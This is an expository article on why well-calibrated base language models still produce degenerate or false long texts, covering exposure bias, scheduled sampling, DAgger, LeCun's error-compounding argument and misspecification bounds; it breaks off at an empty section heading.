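# Miscalibration of base language models in open-ended text generation

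## Why accurate next-word predictions do not guarantee accurate text

A base model is a language model trained only to predict the next token of existing text, before any tuning on instructions or preferences. Tokens are words or parts of words, and a model's vocabulary holds tens of thousands of them. Given the opening of a document (the prefix, or context), a base model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. These probabilities are usually calibrated, meaning that tokens given a 30% probability come next about 30% of the time.

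A model that predicts the next word accurately can still produce long texts that drift off their subject, repeat themselves or state falsehoods fluently. Its probabilities give less warning of these problems than their accuracy on single tokens would suggest. The problems are worst in open-ended generation, such as story writing, where the prefix allows many different continuations. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues observed in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) that repetition and blandness are less of a problem in translation and summarising, where the input determines most of the output.

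### Training and generation

Training scores a model by its log loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each next token in human text. A token given 50% probability has a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and one given 1% has a loss of 4.6 nats. The loss cannot fall to zero because human text is partly unpredictable even to a perfect predictor. Entropy is the same average taken over the model's own samples instead of human text, so it measures how uncertain the model's distribution is. A model that spreads its probability evenly over ten tokens when predicting the next one has an entropy of 2.3 nats at that step.

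During training, the model makes every prediction from the true preceding text, which researchers call teacher forcing. If a document reads "The cat sat on the mat", the model has to predict "mat" after "The cat sat on the", even if it gave "slept" the highest probability as the third word. Teacher forcing is fast because the standard architecture computes the predictions for all positions of a known text in a single pass (Aboulalaâ, 2026, *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*).

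During generation, no known text supplies the next token. The model assigns probabilities to the possible tokens, some rule picks one, and that token is added to the context for the next prediction. This process, called free-running generation, takes one pass through the model per token.

The generated text depends a good deal on the rule that picks each token. Plain sampling draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities. Greedy search always takes the most probable token. Beam search is an approximate search for the most probable text as a whole. It keeps a fixed number of partial texts, extends each by every possible token, and retains only the most probable results.

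Other rules alter the probabilities before drawing a token. Temperature raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one, so a T below one favours likely tokens. At T = 0.5, for example, probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% become roughly 78%, 20% and 2%. Truncation removes unlikely tokens. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p at 90%, it would keep the first two tokens in the example and rescale their original probabilities to 67% and 33%. Unlike top-k sampling, it keeps fewer tokens when one continuation is nearly certain and more when hundreds are reasonable.

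Of all these rules only plain sampling yields text that follows the model's own distribution.

### Next-token calibration

A model has next-token calibration if, of the tokens it gives probability p after human-written prefixes, a fraction p come next. Training on log loss pushes models towards this. If a model gives 70% probability to a set of tokens that come next only 60% of the time, lowering those probabilities to 60% would reduce the loss, so a training run that has found a good minimum should already have made the change. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact version of this argument for whole texts. It takes all texts to which the model gives more than some threshold probability, and compares the share of human texts that fall in this group with the share of the model's own samples that do. The difference equals the slope of the loss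 when one scales the group's probabilities up or down. If the slope is not zero, some rescaling would lower the loss.

Measurements strongly suggest that base models are well calibrated when predicting the next token. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) tested 23 base models from the openly released Pythia and Qwen families on 96 passages of web text from an August 2026 crawl. It compared the probability of each model's top token with how often that token was right, and the average gap was between 0.4 and 1.6 percentage points. It also fitted corrections to the probabilities of 45 models on some passages and scored them on others, which reduced log loss by less than 0.34%. This small gain does not prove that little error remains, since an untried correction might have found more. Later tuning on human preferences tends to worsen calibration,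 which is one reason to study base models separately.

### Calibration is weaker than accuracy

A calibrated forecaster can be useless. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (2013) describes two calibrated weather forecasters in a place where it rains on half the days. One announces a 50% chance of rain every morning, while the other announces either 0% or 100% and is always right. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) explains that calibrated forecasts let you predict how many events in a set will occur, but not which ones.

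The language-model counterpart of the 50% forecaster is a model that ignores the prefix and always predicts overall word frequencies. If "the" makes up 5% of human text, this model gives "the" a 5% probability at every position, and "the" does come next at 5% of positions. The same holds for every other word, so the model is fully calibrated, as Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note. But its samples are gibberish, because each word is drawn independently of the others.

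What the word-frequency model lacks shows up in its loss. For a perfectly calibrated model, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues split the log loss into two parts:

log loss = H(next token | context) + I(next token ; context | prediction)

The H term is the uncertainty that would remain for a perfect predictor. The I term, a conditional mutual information, is the information about the next token that is in the context but missing from the model's prediction. Calibration does not limit the size of the I term. For the word-frequency model, it contains everything that grammar, topic and fact contribute to the choice of a word. Two equally calibrated models can therefore differ enormously in how well they write.

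### What "calibrated output" can mean

Höltgen defines predictions as calibrated on a set of events if their probabilities add up to the number of events that occur. Predictions can therefore be calibrated on one set but not on another. For text longer than a token, researchers and readers mean at least three different things by calibration.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) defines a model as entropy calibrated if its entropy over whole texts it generates equals its log loss on human texts. In symbols, the average of −log p̂(text) must be the same whether the text comes from the model, p̂, or from human writing, p*. Too much entropy is associated with incoherent text, and too little with repetitive text. The idea goes back to *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (Braverman, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which found that the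 entropy of generated text rises as the text gets longer. The 2019 paper also notes that a word-frequency model shows no such rise. Because that model's entropy equals its loss at every step, it also passes the entropy calibration test, even though it generates gibberish.

Semantic calibration concerns the meaning of short answers. A model asked for the capital of France may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or a full sentence, so the probability of any one wording is a poor measure of the model's confidence in the answer. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore sample many answers, group them by meaning, and take the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. The model is semantically calibrated if, among questions where that share is 70%, the most common answer is correct 70% of the time. Base models are often semantically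 calibrated.

A reader of a long text usually wants a probability that each claim in it is true, such as a date, a name or the cause of an event. A model does not output this. As Aboulalaâ stresses, its token probabilities are probabilities that a token comes next, not that an assertion is true. A true statement may receive a low probability only because the model has phrased it unusually. An earlier error can also make a later one more probable. If a generated biography has wrongly made its subject a chemist, "chemistry" will be a very probable word in the sentence about her prize.

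### The chain rule and the stray token

There is nonetheless a strong argument that next-token prediction is enough. The probability of any text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before:

P(w₁, w₂, …, w_T) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(w_T | w₁, …, w_T₋₁)

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. This holds for every distribution over texts, including that of human writing. Suppose 20% of human texts begin with "The", and 5% of those continue with "cat". Then 1% of human texts begin "The cat". A model with both probabilities right will begin 1% of its samples that way, and the same reasoning applies to every later token. So if every conditional probability were right after every prefix, the model's samples would have exactly the distribution of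 human text. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, call this the most tempting defence of next-token predictors. The model even needs to be right only after prefixes that occur in human text, because a model that is exact there never generates any other prefix.

A model's predictions can be slightly wrong at every step and still score almost as well as exact ones. Suppose a model always gives 1% to a token that human text never contains in that place, and divides the remaining 99% just as human writing would. Every genuine token then gets 0.99 of its proper probability, so the loss on human text rises by −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats per token. The figures that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues report for a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters work out at a loss of about 2.3 nats per token, so the defect would add less than half a percent. Comparing top-token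 probabilities with outcomes would hardly reveal it either, because a token that deserves 60% would get 59.4%, a gap well within the errors measured in real models.

If each token a model generates has an independent 1% chance of being a stray token, the chance that a 200-token sample contains none is 0.99^200, or about 13%. The share of samples with at least one stray token is therefore about 87% at 200 tokens, compared with 39% at 50 tokens and above 99% at 500.

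A perfectly calibrated model can still generate tokens that no person would have written in that context. Suppose a model cannot distinguish between 100 equally common contexts, and a particular token always comes next in one of them and never in the other 99. A probability of 1% for that token in all 100 contexts is perfectly calibrated, but on average, 99 of every 100 times the model generates the token, it does so in a context where a person never would.

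A model's excess loss over the unavoidable minimum adds up along the text, so 0.01 nats per token becomes 2 nats over 200 tokens. Braverman and colleagues use a classical inequality to bound how far a model's samples can differ from human text in any bounded property. For the probability that a text has some feature, the difference is at most the square root of twice the total excess. Here the bound is 2, which is no constraint because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1. The bound constrains 200-token texts only if the excess is below 0.0025 nats per token, and this threshold is inversely proportional to text length.

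The 87% figure is easy to overinterpret. The error rate in the example is constant, so a bad token doesn't make later errors more likely, and the share of bad tokens stays at 1% however long the text becomes. Only the chance of a flawless text falls with length. Whether that matters depends on the text. Bachmann and Nagarajan discuss the same calculation for a task with a single correct response, where one wrong token makes the whole response wrong. A story has no single correct version and can still be good with an odd word in it. Bachmann and Nagarajan add that a separate procedure might catch errors and backtrack, in which case accurate individual predictions would still be useful.

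Truncation is the usual remedy. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proves that discarding all tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero probability in true text. In the example, a threshold of 2% would provide this guarantee, but it would also discard every genuine token with a probability under 2%, removing much of the variety of human writing.

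### Where failure can enter

The chain-rule argument holds only if the model is exact and text is sampled from its unmodified probabilities. Even then, it shows only that the generated text is distributed like human text. In practice, generation can fall short at four points, and each has led to an explanation of the problem.

One reason is that a model generating text may have to continue prefixes unlike any in its training text. The training loss weights each context by how often it occurs in that text, so a prefix that no person ever wrote, such as one with a stray token, has practically no weight. Low loss on human text therefore does not show whether the model's predictions after such a prefix are sensible. This is the central problem on the view that models go wrong by continuing their own text. Cao and colleagues, for instance, describe models degrading as they take their own slightly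 erroneous output as input.

But an unfamiliar prefix can arise only after the model has made an error, and most of the stray-token model's samples were spoiled even though unfamiliar prefixes played no part. The accumulation of small errors may therefore be enough to explain the problem. Those who attribute it to imperfect learning ask why the predictions are inexact, and whether more data or larger models would make them accurate enough.

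The argument also does not apply to greedy and beam search, because they do not sample. If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but that sequence occurs only about once in 38,000 attempts and is not a typical result. Similarly, searching even an exact model for its most probable text could return something quite unlike ordinary writing. The view that the most probable text is the wrong target starts from this possibility.

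Finally, people write false things. A perfect model of human text would repeat their mistakes as often as people make them, and better prediction would not remove them. Kalai and colleagues count such errors among the causes of false output, though they argue that a base model would produce some falsehoods even if its training text contained none. Shared misconceptions also complicate the view that base models are calibrated about the meaning of their answers, because that view treats agreement among sampled answers as a guide to correctness. When most writers share a misconception, most samples will agree on it too.

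## The view that models go wrong by continuing their own text

Exposure bias is the mismatch between training a model on human-written prefixes and having it generate from its own, together with any harm this causes. The argument for treating it as the root cause is that one error can lead to more. After a stray token makes the context unfamiliar, the model's next prediction may be worse than usual, which makes a second error more likely. That error moves the context even further from human writing. More training text would make the first error rarer but would do less to prevent the later ones, because human writing contains few examples of how to continue from a model's mistakes.

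The mismatch dates back to teacher forcing, the practice of feeding a network the true previous item during training. *Dynamic Scheduled Sampling with Imitation Loss for Neural Text Generation* (2023) traces teacher forcing to Williams and Zipser's *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks* (1989). Recurrent networks read a sequence one item at a time and carry forward a running summary of it, and teacher forcing makes their training faster and more stable. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues pointed out in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) that an early mistake during generation can put the running summary into a state that never arose in training, and further mistakes may then follow quickly. Later that year, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues named the problem exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent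 Neural Networks* (2015).

### How one mistake can lead to many

The same problem had already come up in imitation learning, where a program learns to copy an expert's actions. A program that copies a careful driver will sometimes steer slightly wrong and drift towards the edge of the road. The driver never went there, so recordings of the driving do not show how to get back. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues explain in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) that next-token prediction is a special case of imitation learning. The action is choosing the next token, given the text so far.

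Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad the drift can get. Suppose a learner has to take T actions, and in the situations that the expert reaches it errs with probability ε. Until its first mistake the learner is in exactly such situations, so the probability that its first mistake comes at step t is at most ε. In the worst case it never finds its way back and errs at every remaining step, which makes T − t + 1 mistakes in all. Adding up over every step at which the first mistake could come gives

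expected mistakes ≤ ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2

This is of order εT². Ross and Bagnell state the bound as εT² itself, which also holds when the error rate varies from step to step and averages ε.

With ε at 0.1% and 100 steps, a learner whose mistakes did not affect later steps would make 0.1 mistakes on average, while the worst case is about 5. Doubling the length to 200 steps doubles the first figure to 0.2 and quadruples the second to about 20.

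Growth of this order can happen. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote a formula that Kääriäinen derived for a sequence-prediction problem in 2006. It applies to a sequence of zeros and ones in which each symbol depends on the one before, so a single mistake reverses every later symbol until another mistake reverses them back. For a learner that errs 1% of the time when it sees the correct previous symbol, the formula gives about 29 mistakes in 100 steps when the learner sees its own previous prediction instead.

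The quadratic growth distinguishes exposure bias from the accumulation of errors at a steady rate, in which the share of bad tokens stays constant. If exposure bias does serious harm, that share should rise as the text goes on. The bound does not show that it will, because it describes the worst case. An error may disrupt later tokens much less in ordinary prose than in a chain of zeros and ones.

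### Training on the situations the learner gets into

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy was an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation). It first trains a learner on the expert's runs. The learner then acts by itself, and the expert labels each situation it gets into with the action the expert would have taken. DAgger adds these labelled situations to the data, trains a new learner on everything collected so far, and repeats. In a racing game, for example, the data soon include the view from the edge of the track and the right way to steer from there.

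The guarantee depends on u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Letting the learner control a run for one more step before the expert takes over changes a single decision. If the learner errs at an average rate of ε in the situations it actually visits, that decision adds at most uε to the expected cost on average. Going from full expert control to full learner control takes T such changes, so the extra cost is at most uTε.

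If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant and the bound grows only in proportion to length. If the expert cannot recover, u can be as large as T, and the bound is back to order εT². The two bounds also use different error rates: in one, ε is measured in situations the expert reaches, and in the other, in situations the learner reaches. Error rates may well be higher in the learner's situations, and relabelling does not help if the learner cannot act well in all of them.

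DAgger also needs an expert who can be consulted about every situation, and the number of training rounds in its guarantee grows roughly in proportion to uT. A text corpus can't replace that expert, because it contains what people wrote after human prefixes and lacks the ideal next word after a model's flawed sentences. Ranzato and colleagues note that computing that word is generally intractable. The remedies that researchers have tried on language models differ mainly in what they use instead of the expert.

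### LeCun's argument that success decays exponentially

Yann LeCun, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, holds that no cure will work while models generate text one token at a time, and calls the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)". He set out the argument in the slides of a July 2023 talk, *Objective-Driven AI*. If any one token has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially with n.

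Writing p for the accuracy of a single step, 1 − e, one can ask how long a task can be before the chance of completing it without error falls to some level s. Setting p^H equal to s and solving for H gives the formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025):

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

With a step accuracy of 99%, a model has even odds of completing a task of 69 steps, and with 99.9% it has even odds of completing one of 693. For a 90% chance of success, the task can have only about 10 steps at the lower accuracy and 105 at the higher. Sinha and colleagues draw a hopeful conclusion from the same algebra, which is that raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% makes the feasible task ten times as long, even though the gain looks tiny on a test of single steps.

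Nobody disputes the algebra. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) identifies three assumptions behind it: the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. Independence has drawn the most comment. LeCun's September 2025 slides state it explicitly, and *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun conceded in a 2024 interview that it is a strong assumption.

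The argument hardly needs errors to be independent, however. By the chain rule, the probability of an error-free answer is the product of the probabilities of avoiding an error at each step, given that none has occurred so far. If the chance of a first error never drops below some fixed e, the probability of an error-free answer after n steps is at most (1 − e)ⁿ. But the chance may not stay above a fixed floor, because a long context can settle much of what comes next. If it were 1% at the first token and fell in inverse proportion to position, a 1,000-token answer would be correct about 93% of the time, compared with 0.004% if it stayed at 1%. These figures are only illustrative, and Sinha and colleagues found that accuracy per step fell over long tasks, rather than rising as in the first case.

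The argument depends even more on the assumption that errors cannot be repaired. Miranda proposes comparing LeCun's formula with a model in which the text can go off track and return. Suppose each step has a 1% chance of taking the text off track and, once it is off, a 10% chance of bringing it back. The text then stays off track for an average of ten steps at a time, and in the long run it is on track about 91% of the time. The chance that it has never gone off track still decays exponentially, but the amount of bad text grows only in proportion to length, as in DAgger's guarantee with a small u.

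The dispute is therefore largely about whether base models can repair their errors. They cannot delete a generated token. They can write "no, that was 1912" and go on, but only if a correction is a likely continuation of the text so far, and writers usually remove errors before publishing. Miranda is mainly interested in systems that add a verifier, which a base model sampling freely lacks. A verifier, such as a program that checks each step of a proof, can trigger another attempt when a step is wrong.

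LeCun's formula does not include exposure bias, because its error rate is no higher after a mistake than before. The formula makes a first error almost certain in a long text, and Ross and Bagnell's bound shows how much damage could follow, so the case is strongest when the two are combined. A reply in the online discussion *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* objects that the damage need not follow from the error, because a text can move away from the distribution of human writing and still be coherent and true. That seems logically right, but only measurement can show how often models produce such text.

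### Scheduled sampling and Huszár's objection

Bengio and colleagues proposed scheduled sampling, which involves conditioning the model on some of its own output during training. A random choice at each position determines whether the model receives the true previous token or one from its own predictions. The true token is nearly always chosen at first, because an untrained model's predictions are close to random, and is chosen less often as training goes on. The target remains the next token of the human text.

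On image captioning, this raised the BLEU score, which measures how many short word sequences a text shares with human references, from 28.8 to 30.6. A system using the method won a major captioning competition in 2015. But when Bengio and colleagues replaced the true words with words picked uniformly at random, the score still rose to 29.2. On CIDEr, another measure of overlap, random words alone produced 1.4 points of the method's 2.6-point gain. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on damaged contexts of any kind, rather than specifically on the model's own errors.

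Scheduled sampling also slows training. *Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) explains that the model has to generate its replacement tokens in order, so it can no longer process all positions of a text at once.

More basically, the targets no longer fit the contexts. In an example from Ranzato and colleagues, the human sentence is "I took a long walk" and the model has so far produced "I took a walk". The fifth word of the human sentence is "walk", so the model learns to write "walk" again.

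Huszár (2015) proved in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* that this flaw does not go away with more data. For example, half of all texts might be "New York" and the other half "Los Angeles". If training always replaces the first word with one sampled from the model, "New" will appear before the target "York" half the time and before "Angeles" the other half. The model that minimises the loss gives each second word a 50% probability whatever the first word is, so half of its samples are "New Angeles" or "Los York". If training replaces the first word only half the time, a quarter of the samples are still wrong.

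In general, the optimum for scheduled sampling lies between the true distribution and one that ignores how the words depend on each other. Statisticians call such a training method inconsistent, because it can miss the true distribution even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. Teacher forcing would get this example exactly right. When Bengio and colleagues trained a model only on its own samples, it scored only 11.2 BLEU. They blame the difficulty of learning from such inputs, but a poor result would also follow from Huszár's analysis. Huszár suspects that scheduled sampling did well in practice partly because training stopped before it reached the optimum.

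He instead attributed the problem to log loss, which penalizes a model heavily for giving real text too little probability but only lightly for giving some to text that nobody would write. A model too simple to match human writing will therefore spread its probability too widely, and its samples will include text no person would produce. On this account, the model's probabilities are already wrong before it starts continuing its own text.

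### Rewarding whole outputs

Reinforcement learning avoids mismatched targets by not prescribing the next word. The model writes a complete output and receives a score for it. Training then makes the chosen words more probable if the score is higher than expected and less probable if it is lower. This almost never works when the model starts out choosing words at random, since it would have to produce a good sentence by chance. Ranzato and colleagues' method, MIXER, therefore begins with ordinary teacher forcing. It then lets the model write the last two or three words of each output itself, and extends that portion backwards in stages until the model writes the whole output.

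MIXER raised the BLEU score from 17.7 to 20.7 for translation and from 27.8 to 29.2 for captioning. Ranzato and colleagues scored summaries by their overlap in word pairs with human-written ones (ROUGE-2), and MIXER raised that score from 13.0 to 16.2. Mixing in the model's own words, as scheduled sampling does, raised the translation score to 20.1 and the captioning score to 28.2 but slightly lowered the summary score, to 12.2.

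These gains are hard to attribute to reducing exposure bias alone, because MIXER both trains the model on its own prefixes and optimizes directly for the evaluation metric. A summarization test partly separates the two effects. Training for ROUGE lowered the BLEU score from 8.2 to 5.8, even though the model had trained on its own output just as much. Training for BLEU did raise the ROUGE score, from 13.0 to 15.1, so the benefit was not always limited to the metric used in training. The outputs were also at most 25 words long, and in all three tasks the input largely determines what the output should contain. Open-ended text is longer and less constrained, and it has no obvious metric to train for.

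### Distillation on the student's own samples

In distillation, a small model (the student) learns to match the next-token probabilities of a larger one (the teacher). The usual version trains on a fixed set of texts, so it has the same mismatch as teacher forcing. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher provides next-token probabilities at each position. This is close to DAgger, with the teacher as an expert that can be queried as often as needed. The main drawback, as Dhakal, Jinadu and colleagues note in *DistillLens* (2026), is that the student has to generate text throughout training.

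*Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a variant that needs less computation, for models that answer questions about images. At each position in a reference answer, the method samples four possible tokens from the student and trains the student to match the teacher's prediction after each one. Sampling from the student worked better than sampling from the teacher, as expected if students need training on their own choices. The full method gave a 2.6% relative improvement over ordinary distillation, but that figure includes the effect of a separate technique for handling images. The student also never moves more than one token away from the reference text, so the training does little to address the long drift that the εT² bound describes.

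Distillation can produce larger gains without addressing exposure bias. Dhakal and colleagues trained a student of 120 million parameters on fixed texts and had it match the teacher's internal layers as well as its final predictions. The student's average score for overlap with reference answers was 21.1, compared with 17.7 under standard distillation. Better output after distillation is therefore weak evidence about what was wrong with the student. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that when no setting of a model's parameters matches the true distribution, methods that add up a loss for each token can still amplify the error in proportion to length, even if they train on the learner's own outputs.

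On-policy distillation also relies on the teacher to continue the student's flawed text sensibly. A teacher trained only on human writing has not seen such text either, so if exposure bias were severe in every model trained this way, the teacher's predictions would be poor where the student needs correction. If the predictions are good, the teacher, a larger model, has learned from human text alone to handle unfamiliar prefixes, and the student may do worse because it has learned less.

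## The view that the fault lies in imperfect learning

When a student model writes badly because it has learned less than its teacher, its probabilities do not fit the data well enough. A second view of miscalibration holds that base models in general have the same problem. On this view, feeding a model its own output does no harm beyond what its errors in fitting human text already imply, and the solution is to fit human text better.

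Plain sampling draws texts from the model's own distribution. If this is close to the distribution of human writing, few samples will contain a mistake, so nearly all will be good regardless of how the model would continue after one. Sample quality therefore depends on how close ordinary training brings the two distributions, and whether they move apart as texts get longer.

### Measuring error over whole texts

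The theory measures closeness by Hellinger distance. For two distributions P and Q, its square is

D_H²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(text) − √Q(text))²

where the sum runs over all possible texts. It is zero if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no text in common. Suppose a model puts a share q of its probability on texts that no person would write, and divides the rest just as human writing does. The squared distance is then 2 − 2√(1 − q), which is close to q when q is small. A model with a 1% chance of a stray token at every step spoils 87% of its 200-token samples, so its squared distance from human text at that length is about 1.27.

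Hellinger distance limits how much worse the model's texts can be than human ones. Take any quality score between 0 and 1, such as a reader's rating of coherence. Then

average score of the model's texts ≥ average score of human texts − D_H

The gap between the two averages is at most half the sum of |P − Q| over all texts. This half-sum is at most D_H, which follows from writing |P − Q| as |√P − √Q| × (√P + √Q) and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If human texts average 0.95 and the distance is 0.1, the model's texts average at least 0.85.

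This bound already counts a text that no person would write fully as an error, even if the model recovers at the next word. The bound therefore holds however badly the model behaves on the unfamiliar prefixes that follow a mistake.

### Why length need not matter

Next-token training looks as if it controls only single predictions. But by the chain rule, the log losses of a text's tokens add up to the negative log probability of the whole text. Minimising the total loss therefore selects the model under which the training texts, taken as wholes, are most probable. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood, and its accuracy is well understood. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, used this fact to revisit the theory of compounding errors. Let Π be the set of models that training can choose from, |Π| their number, and n the number of independent training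 texts. If the true distribution is in Π, then with probability at least 1 − δ the chosen model satisfies

D_H² ≤ 2 ln(|Π|/δ) / n

The bound does not depend on the length of the texts. With a million candidate models, 10,000 training texts and δ at 1%, the squared distance is at most 0.0037, so the distance is at most about 0.06. The average quality score then falls by at most about 0.06, even for texts of ten thousand tokens.

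A model has more chances to go wrong in a longer text, but longer training texts also contain more evidence against a faulty model. The model with a 1% stray-token probability gives every token of human text a log-probability 0.01 nats lower than the true distribution does. Doubling the length of the training texts doubles the evidence in each, so half as many are enough to rule the model out.

The bound is too loose to give useful numbers for real networks. For a model with seven billion 16-bit parameters, ln|Π| is about 78 billion, so the bound guarantees nothing about quality with fewer than about 155 billion training texts. Finer ways of counting models can give tighter bounds. The theorem matters here because it shows that error need not grow with length, even for a model that was never trained on its own output.

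### How this fits with the quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell's worst case of εT² mistakes in a run of T steps is also correct. Their ε is an average error rate per step, measured on the expert's runs, while Foster and colleagues control the chance that a run contains any error.

When an expert always has one right action, a learner that errs on 1% of steps (ε = 0.01) in runs of 100 steps (T = 100) may make one error in every run. In the worst case, the learner, acting alone, makes that error at the start of each run and never recovers, so it makes 100 mistakes per run, or εT². The learner may instead get 99 of every 100 runs completely right and every step of the other one wrong, which averages one mistake per run, or εT. Both cases start from the same per-step error rate, but 100% of runs are spoiled in the first case and 1% in the second.

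Log loss controls the share of runs that contain at least one error. The learner's run and the expert's are identical up to the first error, so this share is the same whether the two are compared on the expert's runs or on the learner's own. Switching from human prefixes to the model's own therefore does not increase it. A run of T steps contains at most T errors, so the expected total grows at most in proportion to T.

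The number of candidate models must also stay fixed as texts get longer. Transformers, the standard architecture, roughly meet this condition because they use the same parameters at every position. If a learner has separate parameters for each step, the number of candidate models rises sharply with T, and the quadratic growth returns.

Human writing also allows many acceptable continuations, unlike an expert with one right action. In this case, the guarantee for a whole-text score still does not depend on length, but it improves only with the square root of the number of training texts. If the score adds up points for each token, the number of texts needed can grow with the square of their length. That limit also applies to methods such as DAgger, which consult the expert about the learner's own runs. Foster and colleagues conclude that such methods have no general advantage in how error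 grows with length, as long as the expert's behaviour is among the candidates and the parameters are shared across steps. These methods can still help in particular cases, for instance by teaching a learner to correct an early action that is too complicated to copy.

The experiments support the theorem better for games than for text. Foster and colleagues trained networks to imitate other networks of the same architecture, which ensured that a perfect copy was possible. In a walking simulation and an Atari game, varying the length of a run from 50 to 500 steps had little effect on the imitator's shortfall in reward. In their language task, which was to close a string of open brackets in the right order, the shortfall grew with length. They attribute this to longer strings needing a more complex network, and a rough measure of the expert network's complexity did rise with length. That explanation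 is consistent with the theorem, but compounding errors could also have produced the result.

### When no available model is right

Misspecification is the case in which no setting of the model's parameters reproduces the true distribution of text. It removes the guarantee. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the best available model can be within a squared Hellinger distance of ε² from the truth while next-token training returns one whose squared distance grows like ε²T, until it reaches a constant level. (Here ε² measures the best model's distance, not an error rate per step.)

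One of their proofs uses a choice between two models. In a version with 100-token texts, each text follows one of three prompts: a common one, one that precedes 7% of texts, and a rare one that precedes 0.1%. The true text is a hundred b's after the rare prompt and a hundred a's after the other two.

- Model A is right except after the rare prompt, where it chooses between a and b by a fair coin flip at every token.
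- Model B is right except after the second prompt, where it has a 20% chance of starting with a b. It then writes a's as it should.

Model A gets about 0.1% of texts wrong and Model B gets 1.4% wrong, but Model A has the higher loss. It gives each of the hundred b's a probability of one half, so it loses 69 nats on every rare text, or 0.069 nats averaged over all texts. Model B loses only 0.22 nats on each text with the second prompt, an average of 0.016. Next-token training therefore selects Model B, even with unlimited data. For texts of 1,000 tokens, the second prompt's share rises to 70% in this construction. Training still selects Model B, which now gets 14% of texts wrong, compared with 0.1% for Model A.

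No model in this example makes errors because it conditions on its own output. Model B continues correctly after its one error. The result worsens with length because Model A's loss on a rare text grows with every token, so training can select an increasingly bad alternative. This choice reflects the lopsided penalty that Huszár criticised in log loss.

Log loss can select a worse model when the candidates are allowed to give true tokens smaller probabilities. If there is no lower limit on these probabilities, it can select a nearly useless model even when a good one is available. In distillation, mixing a little of the teacher's probability into the student's before taking the logarithm prevents this, but a factor of roughly T remains.

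### What better training could achieve

In principle, the data contain enough information to avoid the growth with length. Rohatgi and colleagues adapt a method from statistics, the ρ-estimator. The squared distance between the model it selects and the truth is at most a constant multiple of the best available model's, plus an error that vanishes with more data. The method compares the probabilities that each pair of models gives to whole texts, but replaces the logarithm with a function that stays between −1 and 1, which limits the influence of any single rare text. In the 100-token example, each rare text counts 1 against Model A, and each text with the second prompt counts about 0.056 against Model B. Weighted by frequency, these come to 0.001 and 0.0039, so the method selects Model A. However, the search over pairs is impractical with realistic numbers of models.

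Changing the loss on individual tokens cannot achieve the same result. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that for any method that fits the prediction at each position in turn, there are cases where the squared distance is at least proportional to T times the best available. More data does not remove this Ω(T) barrier. However, the proof uses models with separate parameters for each position, unlike transformers, which limits its relevance to language models. In its example, the best model's squared distance is also only 2 to the power −T, so a factor of T does no practical harm there.

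Other efficient algorithms have limits too. Rohatgi and colleagues study autoregressive linear models, which compute each token's probabilities from a weighted sum of fixed features of the text so far. Next-token training learns these models efficiently if one of them is exactly right. If none is, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a constant factor, or even some factors that grow more slowly than any power of T. The proof relies on an assumption common in cryptography, that it is hard to recover a hidden parity rule from noisy examples. It does not rule out a factor such as the square root of T. For a vocabulary of two tokens, they also give an algorithm that reduces the factor to T/K by learning text in blocks of K tokens, but it is efficient only when K is small.

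The growth with length also depends on how one measures distance. Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, use Kullback–Leibler divergence, which equals the model's expected excess log loss over a whole text. The factor separating the trained model's divergence from that of the best available model does not grow with length. The two-model example shows why. Model B has the lower log loss, so choosing it is not a training error by that measure, although a reader who wants few bad texts would still choose Model A. Even the best model's excess loss may grow with length.

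### When training never finds the right predictor

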